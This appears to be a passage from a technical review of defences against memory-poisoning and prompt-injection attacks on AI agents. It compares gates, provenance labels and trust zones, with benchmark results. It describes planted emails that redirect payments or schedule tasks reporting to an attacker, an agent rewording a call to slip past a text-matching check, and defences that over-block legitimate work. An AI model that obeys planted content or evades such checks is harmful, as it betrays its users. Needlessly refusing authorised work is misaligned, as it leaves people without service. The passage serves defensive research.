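### Why the other defences were uneven

Ma and colleagues also tested four existing defences. Watcher, part of ClawKeeper, uses a second model to audit each write to memory. In PrivSep, a reader without privileged tools passes a structured summary to an actor that has them. ClawGuard derives rules for the current task and checks tool calls against them. MELON predicts which calls the agent would make if it couldn't see the user's request, then blocks any real calls that match, since something other than the user must have prompted them.

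The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with both settings added together. The scenario columns show successful attacks out of 30, and the last two columns show completed tasks out of 60.

| Defence | Extra email recipient | Extra chat channel | Fake documentation | Wrong shop | Tasks done, side effects | Tasks done, source choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 28 | 30 | 18 | 59 | 12 |
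| Watcher | 8 | 26 | 22 | 26 | 56 | 11 |
| ClawGuard | 0 | 28 | 29 | 15 | 50 | 16 |
| MELON | 18 | 27 | 29 | 23 | 59 | 8 |
| PrivSep | 1 | 22 | 21 | 16 | 52 | 15 |
| ZoneClaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 59 |

ClawGuard stopped every attack that added an email recipient but almost none that added a chat channel, although both result in an unwanted message. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an outside email address looking odd by itself, while the channel's name looks like an ordinary internal destination. Attacks that steer the agent's choice of documentation site are even harder to catch, because neither the saved note nor the visit looks unsafe.

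This is good evidence that checking each write or action by itself misses a lot. It is weaker evidence about the four products, because Ma and colleagues adapted all of them. Their version of ClawGuard derives its rules partly from workspace files, which may already contain the planted claim, and their version of MELON uses a simpler comparison method than the original. None of the four tracks where a memory came from, so the table can't show whether ZoneClaw does better than PPMF or TMA-NM.

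### What the Gatekeeper contributes

To check that the Gatekeeper wasn't stopping attacks simply by refusing everything, Ma and colleagues ran 30 trials in which the inbox held three harmless facts and 30 in which it held only the planted mail rule. The Observer preserved the rule in full in 29 trials and left out the address in the other. The Gatekeeper promoted all three facts every time and never promoted the rule. Zero promotions of the rule in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

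The result shows that the Gatekeeper is selective, but it doesn't fully show what the Gatekeeper selects for. Because the harmless items were all facts and the harmful one was a procedure, a Gatekeeper that promoted every fact and refused every procedure would have scored the same. The test included no false facts and no legitimate new procedures, although real procedure changes do arrive by email.

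Repetition didn't wear the Gatekeeper down. In three runs of ten sessions each, an email restated the mail rule in new words every time, and the rule never reached the trusted zone. An undefended agent followed it after the first session in all three runs. (ZoneClaw also held against two attacks built with knowledge of its rules, which a later section covers.)

Ma and colleagues then tested the design with parts removed, using only Sonnet and chat requests. The table shows combined results for both classes of attack, out of 60 trials.

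| Version | Claim reached trusted memory | Attack succeeded | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 | 50 | 35 |
| Full ZoneClaw | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| No distinction between zones | 58 | 39 | 37 |
| Zones, but every observation copied to the trusted zone | 59 | 34 | 25 |
| Gatekeeper sees only the claim and its source | 46 | 5 | 52 |

Separating storage into zones helps little without a working gate to control what enters the trusted zone. When ZoneClaw copied everything into that zone, more than half of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks than with no defence.

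In the last row, the Gatekeeper had no access to the trusted files and promoted most of the attackers' claims, so the cross-check matters for promotion. Yet only five attacks succeeded, because the Executor refused many of the resulting actions. Most of the fall in attack success on these scenarios therefore didn't need the cross-check. Ma and colleagues argue that the Executor's caution is unreliable, and the row above supports them, since the same Executor was much less cautious when the copied claims looked like finished procedures.

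### Other ways to decide what a claim may do

ZoneClaw's choice is all or nothing. If the user asks what last week's IT email was about, the answer may be in OBSERVATIONS.md, which the Planner isn't allowed to read. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, let a claim serve some requests and not others. They rank claims by how far they bind the agent, from description through attribute, preference and rule to permission. A claim's level is

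level(claim) = min{kind of claim, highest kind its source may establish}

SAFE-Mem treats a claim from an outside document only as a description of what the document contains, even when the claim is that the agent has a permission. A model classifies each user request by the kind of claim the answer needs, and SAFE-Mem retrieves only claims of that kind or a higher-ranked kind. The agent can report that a page recommends a product, but can't treat the recommendation as the user's preference.

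With GPT-5.6-terra, SAFE-Mem stored the attacker's claim in 38.0% of attack cases but retrieved it for the targeted request in only 1.1%. The attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.6%. When Li and colleagues instead showed the model the withheld claims with a label, the success rate rose to 6.2%. On GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, the same change raised it from 6.2% to 19.6%. These results support withholding claims over showing them with a label.

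On GPT-5.6-terra, a version of TMA-NM that withholds everything derived from outside content let 2.7% of attacks through, about the same as SAFE-Mem. But the agent could recall only 9.6% of what users had asked it to remember, compared with 86.3% with SAFE-Mem. Much of what people ask an assistant to remember arrives alongside an email or a document. A looser reading of TMA-NM, which checks only security-relevant values, let 39.4% of attacks through.

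*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) promotes a value only after a user or a verifier model has confirmed its exact text at a gate, where they see the value, the original instruction and the source. Until then, the acting model gets a reference to the value but can't read it. The paper includes a computer-checked proof that every argument reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or approved at the gate in exactly that form for that tool. The proof assumes that each approval is correct, and approval means only that the value was authorised, not that it is true.

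When a model acted as verifier, no attack succeeded against PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of dormant memory attacks. But even with a gate that approved everything, only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded, depending on the acting model. The benchmark therefore does little to distinguish a good verifier from a careless one.

### The Gatekeeper is also a model

The attacker's text can sway the Gatekeeper, or any other model that has to judge it. SAFE-Mem avoids this at retrieval because the model that classifies a request sees only the user's words. That model still makes mistakes (with GPT-5.6-terra, it separated requests for a description from all others 94.0% of the time), but an outside document can't cause them.

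Models also misjudge authority when nobody is attacking. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had seven models keep a record of who was allowed to do what as an organisation's rules changed. When the models updated a structured record step by step, they recorded false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. They often mistook a colleague's restatement of an old permission for a new one.

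Two other models then acted on such false permissions in 99.0% of trials. After Cerruti and colleagues corrected the records, they did so in one of 390 trials. The false entries looked like routine business records, which may be why these models were much less cautious than ZoneClaw's Executor. If a Gatekeeper makes the same sort of mistake, the Executor probably won't catch it. Ma and colleagues didn't test permissions that change or expire.

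A stricter rule about sources can block legitimate actions as well as unauthorised ones. When Cerruti and colleagues kept only records whose cited sources all had the power to grant permission, unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter also deleted valid permissions that happened to cite a colleague.

ZoneClaw's roles are also less strictly separated than the diagram of zones suggests, because the operating system does not enforce the separation. The prototype relies on separate contexts, lists of allowed tools, and harness plugins that stop the Planner from reading OBSERVATIONS.md and the Observer from writing anywhere else. A malicious program running on the same machine could presumably change MEMORY.md directly, as the library in NVIDIA's test changed AGENTS.md.

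### Compared with cleaning at the write

DASGuard has to recognise control content when it appears. If ZoneClaw's Observer fails to spot that a line is dangerous, there is no immediate harm, because everything it records starts with no authority. The Gatekeeper later decides whether to promote the claim, and that decision has to be right. It can compare the claim with the trusted files at that point, but if it wrongly promotes an attacker's text, that text gets the same standing as the user's own preferences.

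If DASGuard is too strict and removes a legitimate line, the agent loses it, whereas ZoneClaw keeps the line and its source so the user can confirm it later. But ZoneClaw also keeps the attacker's text on disk and depends on the roles staying separate, while a line that DASGuard has removed can't trigger an attack from that file.

DASGuard covers more of the workspace than ZoneClaw, whose zones cover only the agent's instruction, memory and tool files. DASGuard also inspects edits to project notes and configuration files, like those in Tan and colleagues' release-report attack.

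## Checking the source at the moment of action

When an agent saves a claim, nobody knows what the agent will later use it for. An account number from an email is harmless in an inbox summary but can do a lot of harm in a payment. MemPoison showed that filters that run when the agent writes let through records that only become harmful later. A defence therefore needs another check when a saved text is about to support an action, because only then can it compare the text's source with the damage the action could do.

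There are two ways to make this check. The harness can show the source label to the model and rely on the model not to take an unsafe action. Or an enforcement gate outside the model can compare the label with the proposed action and block the action if the label doesn't permit it.

### A payment at PPMF's gate

PPMF sorts every tool call into one of five risk classes, and each class requires a minimum level of trust. Xu, Xiao and colleagues assigned the classes from the tools' definitions before running any tests, so nothing in a memory can change them.

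| Risk class | Examples | Trust required |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching, inspecting a page | External |
| Navigation | Opening a saved workflow or an account page | User history |
| Outside effect | Posting, sending an email, deleting a file | User-confirmed |
| Purchase | Checkout, booking, payment | User-confirmed |
| Credentials | Changing a password | User-confirmed |

The gate allows a call if

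min{trust(m) : m supports the call} ≥ required(risk class)

where m ranges over the memories behind the call's arguments. Suppose that in March an email claims to give a supplier's new account number, and the agent saves a note that the user pays this supplier at that account. The note doesn't mention the email, but the harness has recorded its source as external. In April the user asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice, and the agent proposes a payment to the new account. PPMF then takes four steps:

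1. It classifies the call as a purchase, which requires user-confirmed support.
2. It looks for the memories behind the account number. If the agent cited a memory by its identifier, PPMF uses that one. Otherwise it puts the number into a standard form and searches the memories' metadata for it, which leads to the March note.
3. It takes the least trusted match. If the user's history also mentions the new account, the payment still has only the authority of the email. A confirmed memory about the old account doesn't match, so it can't help.
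4. External is below user-confirmed, so PPMF denies the payment or asks the user to confirm that account.

If the user confirms, the interface records the confirmation for that user, account and type of action, and the payment goes through on the second attempt.

When the search finds only part of the account number, or none of it, PPMF counts every memory the agent has retrieved as support, so a single external memory is enough to block the payment. Xu, Xiao and colleagues tested the matching on 100 cases designed to confuse it, for example with an alias in place of the account number. PPMF stopped all 50 attacks and allowed all 50 actions that the user had confirmed.

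The table counts an account number that the user typed last month only as user history, so the gate would stop even a payment to that account until the user confirmed the number. The gate allows payments, emails and deletions only when the user has confirmed the target. The finer levels of trust affect only what the agent may read or open without asking.

### What PPMF's zero assumes

No attack got past PPMF in any of the main tests. For one of them, Xu, Xiao and colleagues built a small web sandbox where an attack counted only if it caused a real change on a local server, such as a sent email or an updated password. Without a defence, all 20 attacks succeeded. With a content filter, six succeeded, and the filter also blocked all five legitimate actions. PPMF stopped all 20 attacks and allowed all five legitimate actions. In a separate test, it added about 0.15 milliseconds per case.

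As in the tests with missing labels, every legitimate high-risk action came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem. They show that the gate works as specified, even after a model has rewritten the memory. They don't measure how many confirmations a real user would have to give, or how often an attacker could persuade the user to give one.

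The zero attack success rate also depends on the harness having the right confirmations and risk classes, since attacks got through when either was corrupted. The gate checks each call separately, and Xu, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of low-risk calls could add up to something harmful.

Confirmed actions can also fail if the agent doesn't retrieve the memory that carries the confirmation. With 20 distracting memories added and the ten best matches retrieved, only 79.4% of confirmed actions went through. Retrieving 20 memories raised this to 99.0%. In both cases, poor retrieval blocked some legitimate actions but let no attacks through.

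### Approvals that cover one action

A gate that asks the user for approval can fail if the approval is too broad. If the user approves "the payment tool", for example, an attacker can reuse that approval for a different payment. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (May 2026), Maloyan and Namiot proposed that each approval should cover one exact action and work only once.

The main example is a scheduled task on OpenClaw. An email recommends a daily health check and includes an attacker's web address. The agent keeps the address in its note about the email. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent schedules a task that reports to the attacker. OpenClaw reserves its scheduling tool for the owner, but this doesn't prevent the attack, because the owner did make the request.

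Maloyan and Namiot's gate allows an action if every source behind it is trusted, or if the owner has approved that exact action. An approval holds an expiry time, a number that the gate accepts only once, the identity of the approver, and a fingerprint of the action:

fingerprint = hash(kind of action, sources, arguments, target, device)

If the agent changes the web address after the owner approves, the fingerprint no longer matches. The approval also has to arrive on a separate channel that the model can't write to, such as a companion device. The model therefore can't approve its own action, and text on a web page saying the owner already agreed doesn't count as approval.

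PPMF tries to find the particular memories behind an argument, whereas Maloyan and Namiot treat everything that has entered the model's context since the session began as a possible source, so rewording a value doesn't hide where it came from. But one email from a stranger then makes every later consequential action in the session require approval, which is the familiar drawback of Biba's low-water mark.

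Maloyan and Namiot had not yet measured how well the gate works, but they had preregistered an evaluation with at least 200 runs per condition. In May they had a design, a proof that rests on seven assumptions about the harness, and 42 software tests. A prototype covered five of the ten points where the harness would have to intercept the agent.

Maloyan and Namiot ran a small test of the weaker alternative, showing the model a warning. They gave a model the saved note, wrapped in OpenClaw's markers for untrusted content and accompanied by its security warning, and then made the owner's request. In 19 of 20 runs, the model scheduled the task with the attacker's address. This is worrying, but the owner had asked for the health check in that email, so the model was partly doing as it was told. An owner who makes that request might also approve the task at the gate, unless they notice the strange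 address. Maloyan and Namiot want the approval screen to show the action in full, but they leave the question of whether people read it to later work.

### AGATE and the limits of matching text

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes a similar gate, tested on working agent software. Each approval covers one session and one exact set of parameters. By default it lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses. The operator can also allow a tool in advance, with limits on the amount per call and in total.

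AGATE runs a separate check on where the data in a call came from. It stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches of text that the agent has read, and looks for the same stretches in the fields of an outgoing call. This can catch a payment that contains an attacker's value, or a call that would send out private text. AGATE uses no language model for either decision.

In one test, the user asks the agent to clean up a mailbox and to delete mail permanently only if a standing authorisation exists. A memory file contains a false claim that one does. AGATE blocked the agent's first attempt because text in the call's parameters matched an untrusted source. After the agent rewrote the parameters, the text no longer matched and the call to the deletion tool went through. The tool was a dummy, so no mail was lost. The operator had presumably already allowed the tool in general, since an approval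 for the original parameters wouldn't have covered the new ones.

The same check also blocks some legitimate copying of text. AGATE denied at least one call in six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute five of the eight denials to ordinary reuse of a file's contents and two to files with similar names. The remaining denial correctly applied the configured rule. They didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result of the denials. Separately, they stopped scanning the fields where the agent describes or justifies a command, which removed four false denials.

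Matching text is a poor substitute for a stored label, because honest work often involves copying and rewording easily avoids a match. Rewording also gets past AGATE's data check because the check allows the call when it finds no match. PPMF instead falls back on the trust level of the least trusted memory in view. If an account number were reworded, AGATE's check would probably allow the call and PPMF would refuse it.

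AGATE's authorisation check seems more robust. On 12 business workflows, it refused 11 requests when the operator had allowed no tools in advance, and five when the operator had allowed 22. One of the 11 was a refund that relied on a forged standing authorisation. These refusal counts don't show how many attacks AGATE prevented or how much ordinary work would still have been possible under the stricter setting.

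The comparison with an unblocked agent is also hard to interpret. On OpenCode, where AGATE could only record activity, the agent made the targeted business call in all 12 workflows. On DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls, the agent made that call in two, and one of those was a legitimate message. But the harnesses differ in other ways, including whether the test's instruction about the scenario reached the agent.

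### Learning the rule instead of writing it

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written rules with a small trained network outside the agent. The network uses the user's request and the outside material to choose between the agent's proposed action and an alternative, which may be a refusal. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice to account B, and the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C, the agent may take the amount from the invoice but not the recipient. A gate would block the payment to C and leave the invoice unpaid, while PROVISO can choose a payment to B if the agent has prepared one.

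On AgentDojo, 0.28% of attacks succeeded with PROVISO, and the agent completed 85.4% of tasks while under attack. With BIPIA, an older defence, slightly fewer attacks succeeded (0.20%), but the agent completed 81.3% of tasks. The higher task completion rate is therefore better evidence for PROVISO than the low attack success rate. It is less clear that source labels produced this result, because on this benchmark the network received outside material as part of the two candidate actions, without a separate label.

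PROVISO needs labelled examples from each setting where it will run. Before it can choose between two full courses of action, it also has to try both in a copy of the environment. Yan and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to fool the network. A learned rule also offers no guarantee like the one PPMF gets from its fixed comparison.

### Showing the label to the model

These defences would be unnecessary if models declined to act on text labelled "untrusted". The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and CarryoverBench reports the more pessimistic results.

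Xu and colleagues tested the notice described earlier, an instruction to treat the memory and heartbeat files as data, on three models and both channels. Planted text triggered less often in only one of the six combinations, GLM-5 with scheduled tasks, where the rate was 62.5% instead of 100%. The researchers found only one trial in which GLM-5 had accepted the reasoning in the notice. A rerun without the notice produced a similar drop, so the improvement may be due to chance.

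The overall ASR fell from 66.7% to 48.5% for Qwen3-235B, from 24.2% to 12.1% for GLM-5 and from 16.7% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all of the drop came from agents planting the attacker's text less often. This is a little odd because the harness adds the notice only to files that already have content, and Xu and colleagues say the files start with only headings. If the agents hadn't seen the notice before they saved the attacker's text, some of the drop may be variation between runs.

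*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) reported a much more favourable result in November. The test simulates a back-office assistant that handles details of twenty invented companies over 60 sessions, such as the account to pay or the person to bill. Each run plants 30 items in outside documents. For each item, the user makes a request that depends on the same detail between one and 40 sessions later. Five runs give 150 planted items per model.

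A third of the items tell the agent to send copies of material to an outside address, a third contradict a value the user has given, and a third supply a value the user never gave. The harness labels the user's statements as trusted and anything the agent notes after reading an outside document as untrusted. Motwani compared no labels, labels that the model can see but nothing enforces, and the same labels enforced by a gate. The table gives the results in percent.

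| Model | Planted items saved | ASR, no defence | ASR, labels shown | ASR, labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43 | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Without labels, most of the saved items later succeeded, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that the trigger stage adds little protection. A keyword filter on writes made no difference for any model.

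Labels helped all six models choose between trusted and untrusted entries. In all 990 cases where a model could see both kinds and relied on one, it picked the trusted one. The models differed when there was only an untrusted entry. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 did not act on it in any of 566 cases. GPT-6 Luna did so in 19 of 196 cases, GPT-6.1 Terra in 145 of 214, and Llama in 347 of 349.

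### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies tested different models, and Motwani's hosted models are newer than the ones Xu and colleagues used. Vendors train their models to give less weight to content that arrives through tools, so newer models may follow labels more closely. But this can't be the whole explanation. In August, Zhan and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a label on each memory cut unauthorised actions from about half of cases to a few percent.

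The instructions around the label probably matter more. In CarryoverBench, the notice contradicted Nanobot's own instructions, which told the model to follow saved preferences and scheduled tasks without asking. Motwani's models had no such conflict, and their prompt gave them the easy option of replying that they wanted to ask the user. An agent running a scheduled task doesn't have that option because no user is there to answer.

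The notice also covered the whole file, whereas Motwani labelled each entry, which let the model prefer one entry over another. This difference probably matters, but a blanket label can still stop a model. Motwani reports that when Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the lowest authority of any source in the session, the models completed only about 5% of authorised tasks. Since those models followed a blanket label even when it blocked authorised work, Nanobot's conflicting instructions seem the more likely cause.

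Motwani reports that when Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the lowest authority of any source in the session, the models completed only about 5% of authorised tasks. The models followed this blanket label even when it kept them from doing authorised work, which suggests that Nanobot's conflicting instructions are the likelier cause.

For Claude, the disagreement comes mostly from small numbers. With the notice in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only two planted texts in 66 tasks. Both triggered, but two cases are too few to show much about how Claude treats labels.

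The attacks also differ, since those in CarryoverBench are disguised as routine workflow that the agent should continue, while most of Motwani's are plain values such as an account number. Motwani's planted texts are also fixed templates, so more persuasive texts might well raise the figures for shown labels.

### What enforcement adds

Motwani's gate doesn't let an untrusted memory start an action, and a value from the user always takes precedence over one from outside. If a request would use an untrusted value, the user sees the value and its source and decides whether to approve it. An approved value then counts as the user's own statement.

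With this gate, attacks succeeded only on Llama, and each one went through a prompt that the simulated user wrongly approved. In the main test, that user approved one in ten bad prompts. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for more and less careful users.

| Model | Never approves a bad prompt | Approves 10% | Approves 30% | Approves 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 |
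| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The other three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama's rate is roughly a third of the user's error rate. This makes sense because only a third of the planted items supply a value the user never gave, and the gate can resolve the other two kinds without human input.

The three models that never acted on untrusted entries produced no bad approval prompts, so even a careless user had nothing harmful to approve. Showing models the label is therefore useful even when a gate enforces it. The gate protects against models that ignore labels, and models that respect them leave users with fewer decisions to get wrong.

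A developer can't safely rely on the model alone, because it is hard to predict how reliably a model will follow labels. With labels shown, 1% of attacks succeeded on GPT-6 Luna and 15% on GPT-6.1 Terra, though both models come from the same company. A model update could remove the protection without any change to the harness.

The PPMF tests support the same conclusion with much weaker models. Naming the source in each note didn't stop attacks when only the model read the notes. When a simple filter outside the model checked the same notes for their source, no attack succeeded in any of the four settings that Xu, Xiao and colleagues tried. But the filter read the source from the note's text, where an attacker might forge it, so it is safer to enforce a label kept in the harness's own records.

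## What the defences cost in ordinary use

Most of the email and documents an agent reads are harmless, so a defence runs mostly when nobody is attacking. It can block legitimate actions, ask the user questions, lose useful facts, and use extra computing time and money. Designers can often reduce one of these problems by making another worse. For example, a gate that refuses doubtful payments could instead ask the user to confirm them, which would block fewer legitimate payments but interrupt the user more often. A study that reports only one of these problems can therefore make a defence look less disruptive than it is.

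### One exchange for each outside fact

Motwani repeated the simulated back-office runs without the planted items. Each run had 105 requests with known correct answers. The requests drew on 20 details that the user had stated and 15 that arrived only in outside documents, such as a supplier's email giving its bank account.

The table shows the results as percentages of requests. "Unaided" means the agent completed the request correctly without involving the user. The last four columns describe the enforced defence.

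| Model | Unaided, no defence | Unaided, labels shown | Unaided, enforced | User confirmed a value | Model asked the user | Detail missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 86 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 75 | 86 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95 | 82 | 86 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98 | 90 | 86 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 70 | 86 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
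| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89 | 75 | 86 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

With enforcement, every model ended up at 86%, and the last three columns add up to 14% (15/105) in every row. Each outside fact required one exchange with the user, the first time the agent had to act on it. The harness then stored the answer as the user's own statement, so the user never had to supply the same detail twice.

The models differ in the kind of exchange they have with the user. Llama proposes the supplier's account number despite the labels, so the gate shows the user the number and its source. Sonnet and Gemini respond to the label with an open question, before the gate has anything to check. Motwani thinks a confirmation is arguably easier for the user, who only has to check a value rather than find it. If confirmed requests count as completed, Llama's completion rate is 96% and Terra's is 92%.

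The 86% figure wouldn't apply to other workloads, because the number of exchanges depends on how many outside facts the agent relies on, and hardly at all on how often it uses them. Twice as many requests about the same details would have halved the share that needed an exchange, to about 7%. An owner who deals with new suppliers every week would get more questions. So would one whose suppliers keep changing banks, which never happens in the simulation.

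Motwani's labels are also fairly coarse. Anything the model notes after reading an outside document in the same session becomes untrusted, which overstates the burden on ordinary use by an unknown amount. On the other hand, the simulated user always knows the right answer and gives it at once. A real user might look up the account number in the same email that the agent had marked as untrusted. The question would then waste the user's time, and the harness would store the email's number as trusted.

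### Why labels alone cost more

Sonnet completed 75% of requests unaided when it only saw the labels, and 86% when a gate also enforced them. The difference comes from how the harness merges memories.

Every five sessions, the harness combines entries about the same topic. In the labels-only condition, the combined entry takes the lowest trust level and the earliest expiry date of its parts. Suppose the agent has saved a supplier's account number from an email, and Sonnet asks the user for the number before paying. The user's answer is trusted at first, but at the next merge the harness combines it with the note from the email, and the result is untrusted. When the next invoice arrives, Sonnet sees only an untrusted number and asks again.

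In this condition, 55 of Sonnet's 130 exchanges were about a detail the user had already supplied, as were 80 of Gemini's 155 and 54 of Haiku's 129. These repeated questions disappeared in the enforced version because it never merges trusted entries with untrusted ones. Llama did better with labels alone (93%) only because it never asks questions and nothing stopped it from using untrusted values.

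An attacker's note can do the same damage to a detail the user has stated. In the runs with planted items, the detail Sonnet needed was missing in 12% of requests with labels alone and 2% under enforcement.

The blanket label that Zhan and colleagues tested is a more extreme case of the same problem. With it, models completed only about 5% of authorised tasks. Nearly all of those completions came from GPT-5.4 mini, which completed 35.1% of its authorised tasks because it often ignored the labels, but also took 34.6% of the unauthorised actions. Five of the other six models completed no authorised tasks. Labels therefore avoid disrupting authorised work only if the harness keeps them attached to the right entries.

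### Legitimate actions blocked

A filter that discards records based on their source can block a lot of work without asking anyone. The source filter that Cerruti and colleagues tested let through only about half of legitimate actions overall, and 28% in finance. They also tried having the model only extract what had changed in each new batch of messages, while ordinary code updated the list of permissions. The share of legitimate actions let through still fell from 93.0% to 68.6%, mainly because the model missed some permissions people had granted.

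Rebuilding the whole record from the full history after every third batch worked much better. On average across three domains, unauthorised actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3% and legitimate ones rose from 94.5% to 96.0%. This took more computing, because the model that writes the memory had to read 1.2 to 3.0 times as much text.

The timing of the rebuild matters a great deal. In one small procurement test, 2.5% of unauthorised requests went through when the rebuild came after the last misleading message, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it. These histories also contained no attacker. If a history contained a planted email, the model would read it again at every rebuild, so the harness would still need source labels.

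Other defences block less. DASGuard made errors on 12 of 92 harmless steps, which is enough to notice. The score on 30 ordinary office tasks was 47.0% with ZoneClaw and 50.6% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Why TMA-NM and PPMF report no loss

Louck reports that TMA-NM allowed 100% of legitimate actions, the same as an undefended agent. PPMF also scored 100% in its main tests. Both results are compatible with Motwani's 86%, because the three studies define success differently.

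TMA-NM's 100% figure covers actions whose key value is supported by two independent trusted sources. Louck separately reports that TMA-NM automatically allowed none of the legitimate actions that rest on an outside value without that support. It sends them all to the user for a one-time confirmation. If a supplier's new account number arrived only by email, TMA-NM would ask the user about it, much as Motwani's gate does.

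How often the user is asked also depends on how many sources the rule requires. If two sources support a payment, TMA-NM allows it under the default rule but asks the user under a rule that requires three. Louck hasn't measured how often routine actions have two independent trusted sources. A small supplier's bank account may well have none.

PPMF's 100% figure excludes the effort of getting confirmations, because its legitimate test cases already include them. Xu, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study long-term confirmation fatigue.

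Motwani's "unaided" column is stricter than either, because it penalises every exchange with the user. It is probably the best guide to what the agent would be like to use, but it treats a quick confirmation as being as bad as a failed payment.

### Counting approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, from a team at Microsoft, proposes a way to put such results on one scale. It counts the approvals each task needs and reports the completion rate for a given allowance of approvals, k:

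TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals each ÷ all tasks

Suppose an agent completes six of ten tasks alone, completes three more with one approval each, and fails the last. Its TCR@0 is 60% and its TCR@1 is 90%. How useful the agent is depends on how much its owner minds being asked for approval.

The Microsoft team argues that earlier studies of defences such as FIDES and CaMeL made an unfair comparison. Those studies compared a defended agent, with no user approvals allowed, to an undefended agent that could take any action. They found that the defences reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. But many real agents already need approval for some actions. GitHub Copilot, for example, asks the user to approve any tool call that does more than read.

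An agent that uses source labels can need fewer approvals than one that asks before every consequential action, because the gate needs to ask only when an action breaks the policy. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. The team's own agent, Prudentia, which knows the policy and takes it into account when planning, reduced them by a factor of up to 1.9. An owner who already approves every email will have less to approve, but one whose agent has been acting without asking will have more.

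These counts understate the annoyance because they include only successful tasks. In most failed runs, the agent kept attempting actions that broke the policy. The team reasonably assumes that a person would notice and stop it, but that person would already have seen at least a few pointless prompts.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action. This is much less tiring, but it is riskier than the single-action approvals that Maloyan and Namiot propose, because one careless endorsement also approves any item an attacker has put in the list.

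### Whether users read the prompts

A confirmation is only a check if the user reads it, and attacks on Llama succeeded more often when Motwani made the simulated user more careless. Motwani set the level of carelessness in advance, but real users would probably grow more careless as they saw more prompts.

Some published evidence supports this, although little of it concerns agents. Motwani cites Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser security warnings, in which the share of users who clicked through varied widely and was sometimes high. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in 2026 that repeated approval requests from agents wear down the scrutiny those requests depend on. Nobody has yet tested Motwani's prompts on people.

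In the runs without an attacker, Llama produced about ten confirmation prompts per 100 requests, and approval was the right answer to every one. An owner who sees a planted account number only once a year might therefore approve it out of habit. Showing the source in the prompt helps, but a forged supplier email can look the same there as a genuine one, and the owner may need to make a phone call to tell them apart.

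This is a good reason to keep the number of prompts low, even if that takes more computing. It also counts against simply telling the model to be suspicious. Motwani cites a study by Kwon in which an instruction to distrust memory prevented wrong decisions only because the model passed every request to the user, which effectively removes the benefit of having memory.

### Useful facts lost

In Motwani's defence, untrusted entries expire after 20 sessions. Expiry limits how long a planted note can remain in memory before it is triggered, but it also deletes correct entries, such as a supplier's real account number. With enforcement, a needed detail was missing in 2% of requests for Sonnet, 1% for Gemini and 4% for Llama, compared with none for any of the three without a defence. Confirming a fact protects it from expiry, so the facts most at risk are those the agent doesn't need until months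 later.

Agents also lose facts when no defence is in place. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight legitimate account numbers that arrived in outside documents, although it saved 14 of 15 contact addresses. Zhan and colleagues tested seven models with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, and the models kept a particular statement by the user only 61.5% of the time. The losses from expiry look fairly small by comparison, though the two tests are very different.

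In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured a less visible loss by asking an agent 255 questions about long, ordinary conversations, with no attacker, in each of three runs. One of the defences had a language model decide whether to trust or drop each retrieved memory. The model dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but the agent retrieved ten per question, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found only two whose text gave a good reason to drop them.

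Accuracy barely changed (up 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +3.8), presumably because the agent could usually answer from the memories that remained. The test is lenient compared with tasks that depend on one particular memory. For example, an agent that needs a specific account number to make a payment can't proceed without it, even if it still has nine other memories.

Bhowmik also tested a provenance check, which blocked nothing and had no drawbacks in this test. We can learn very little about provenance tracking from this result, because the dataset doesn't record where each turn of the conversation came from. The harness treated every turn as the user's own, so there was nothing for the check to block. In Motwani, the drawbacks came entirely from outside facts, which this test didn't include.

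### Computing time and money

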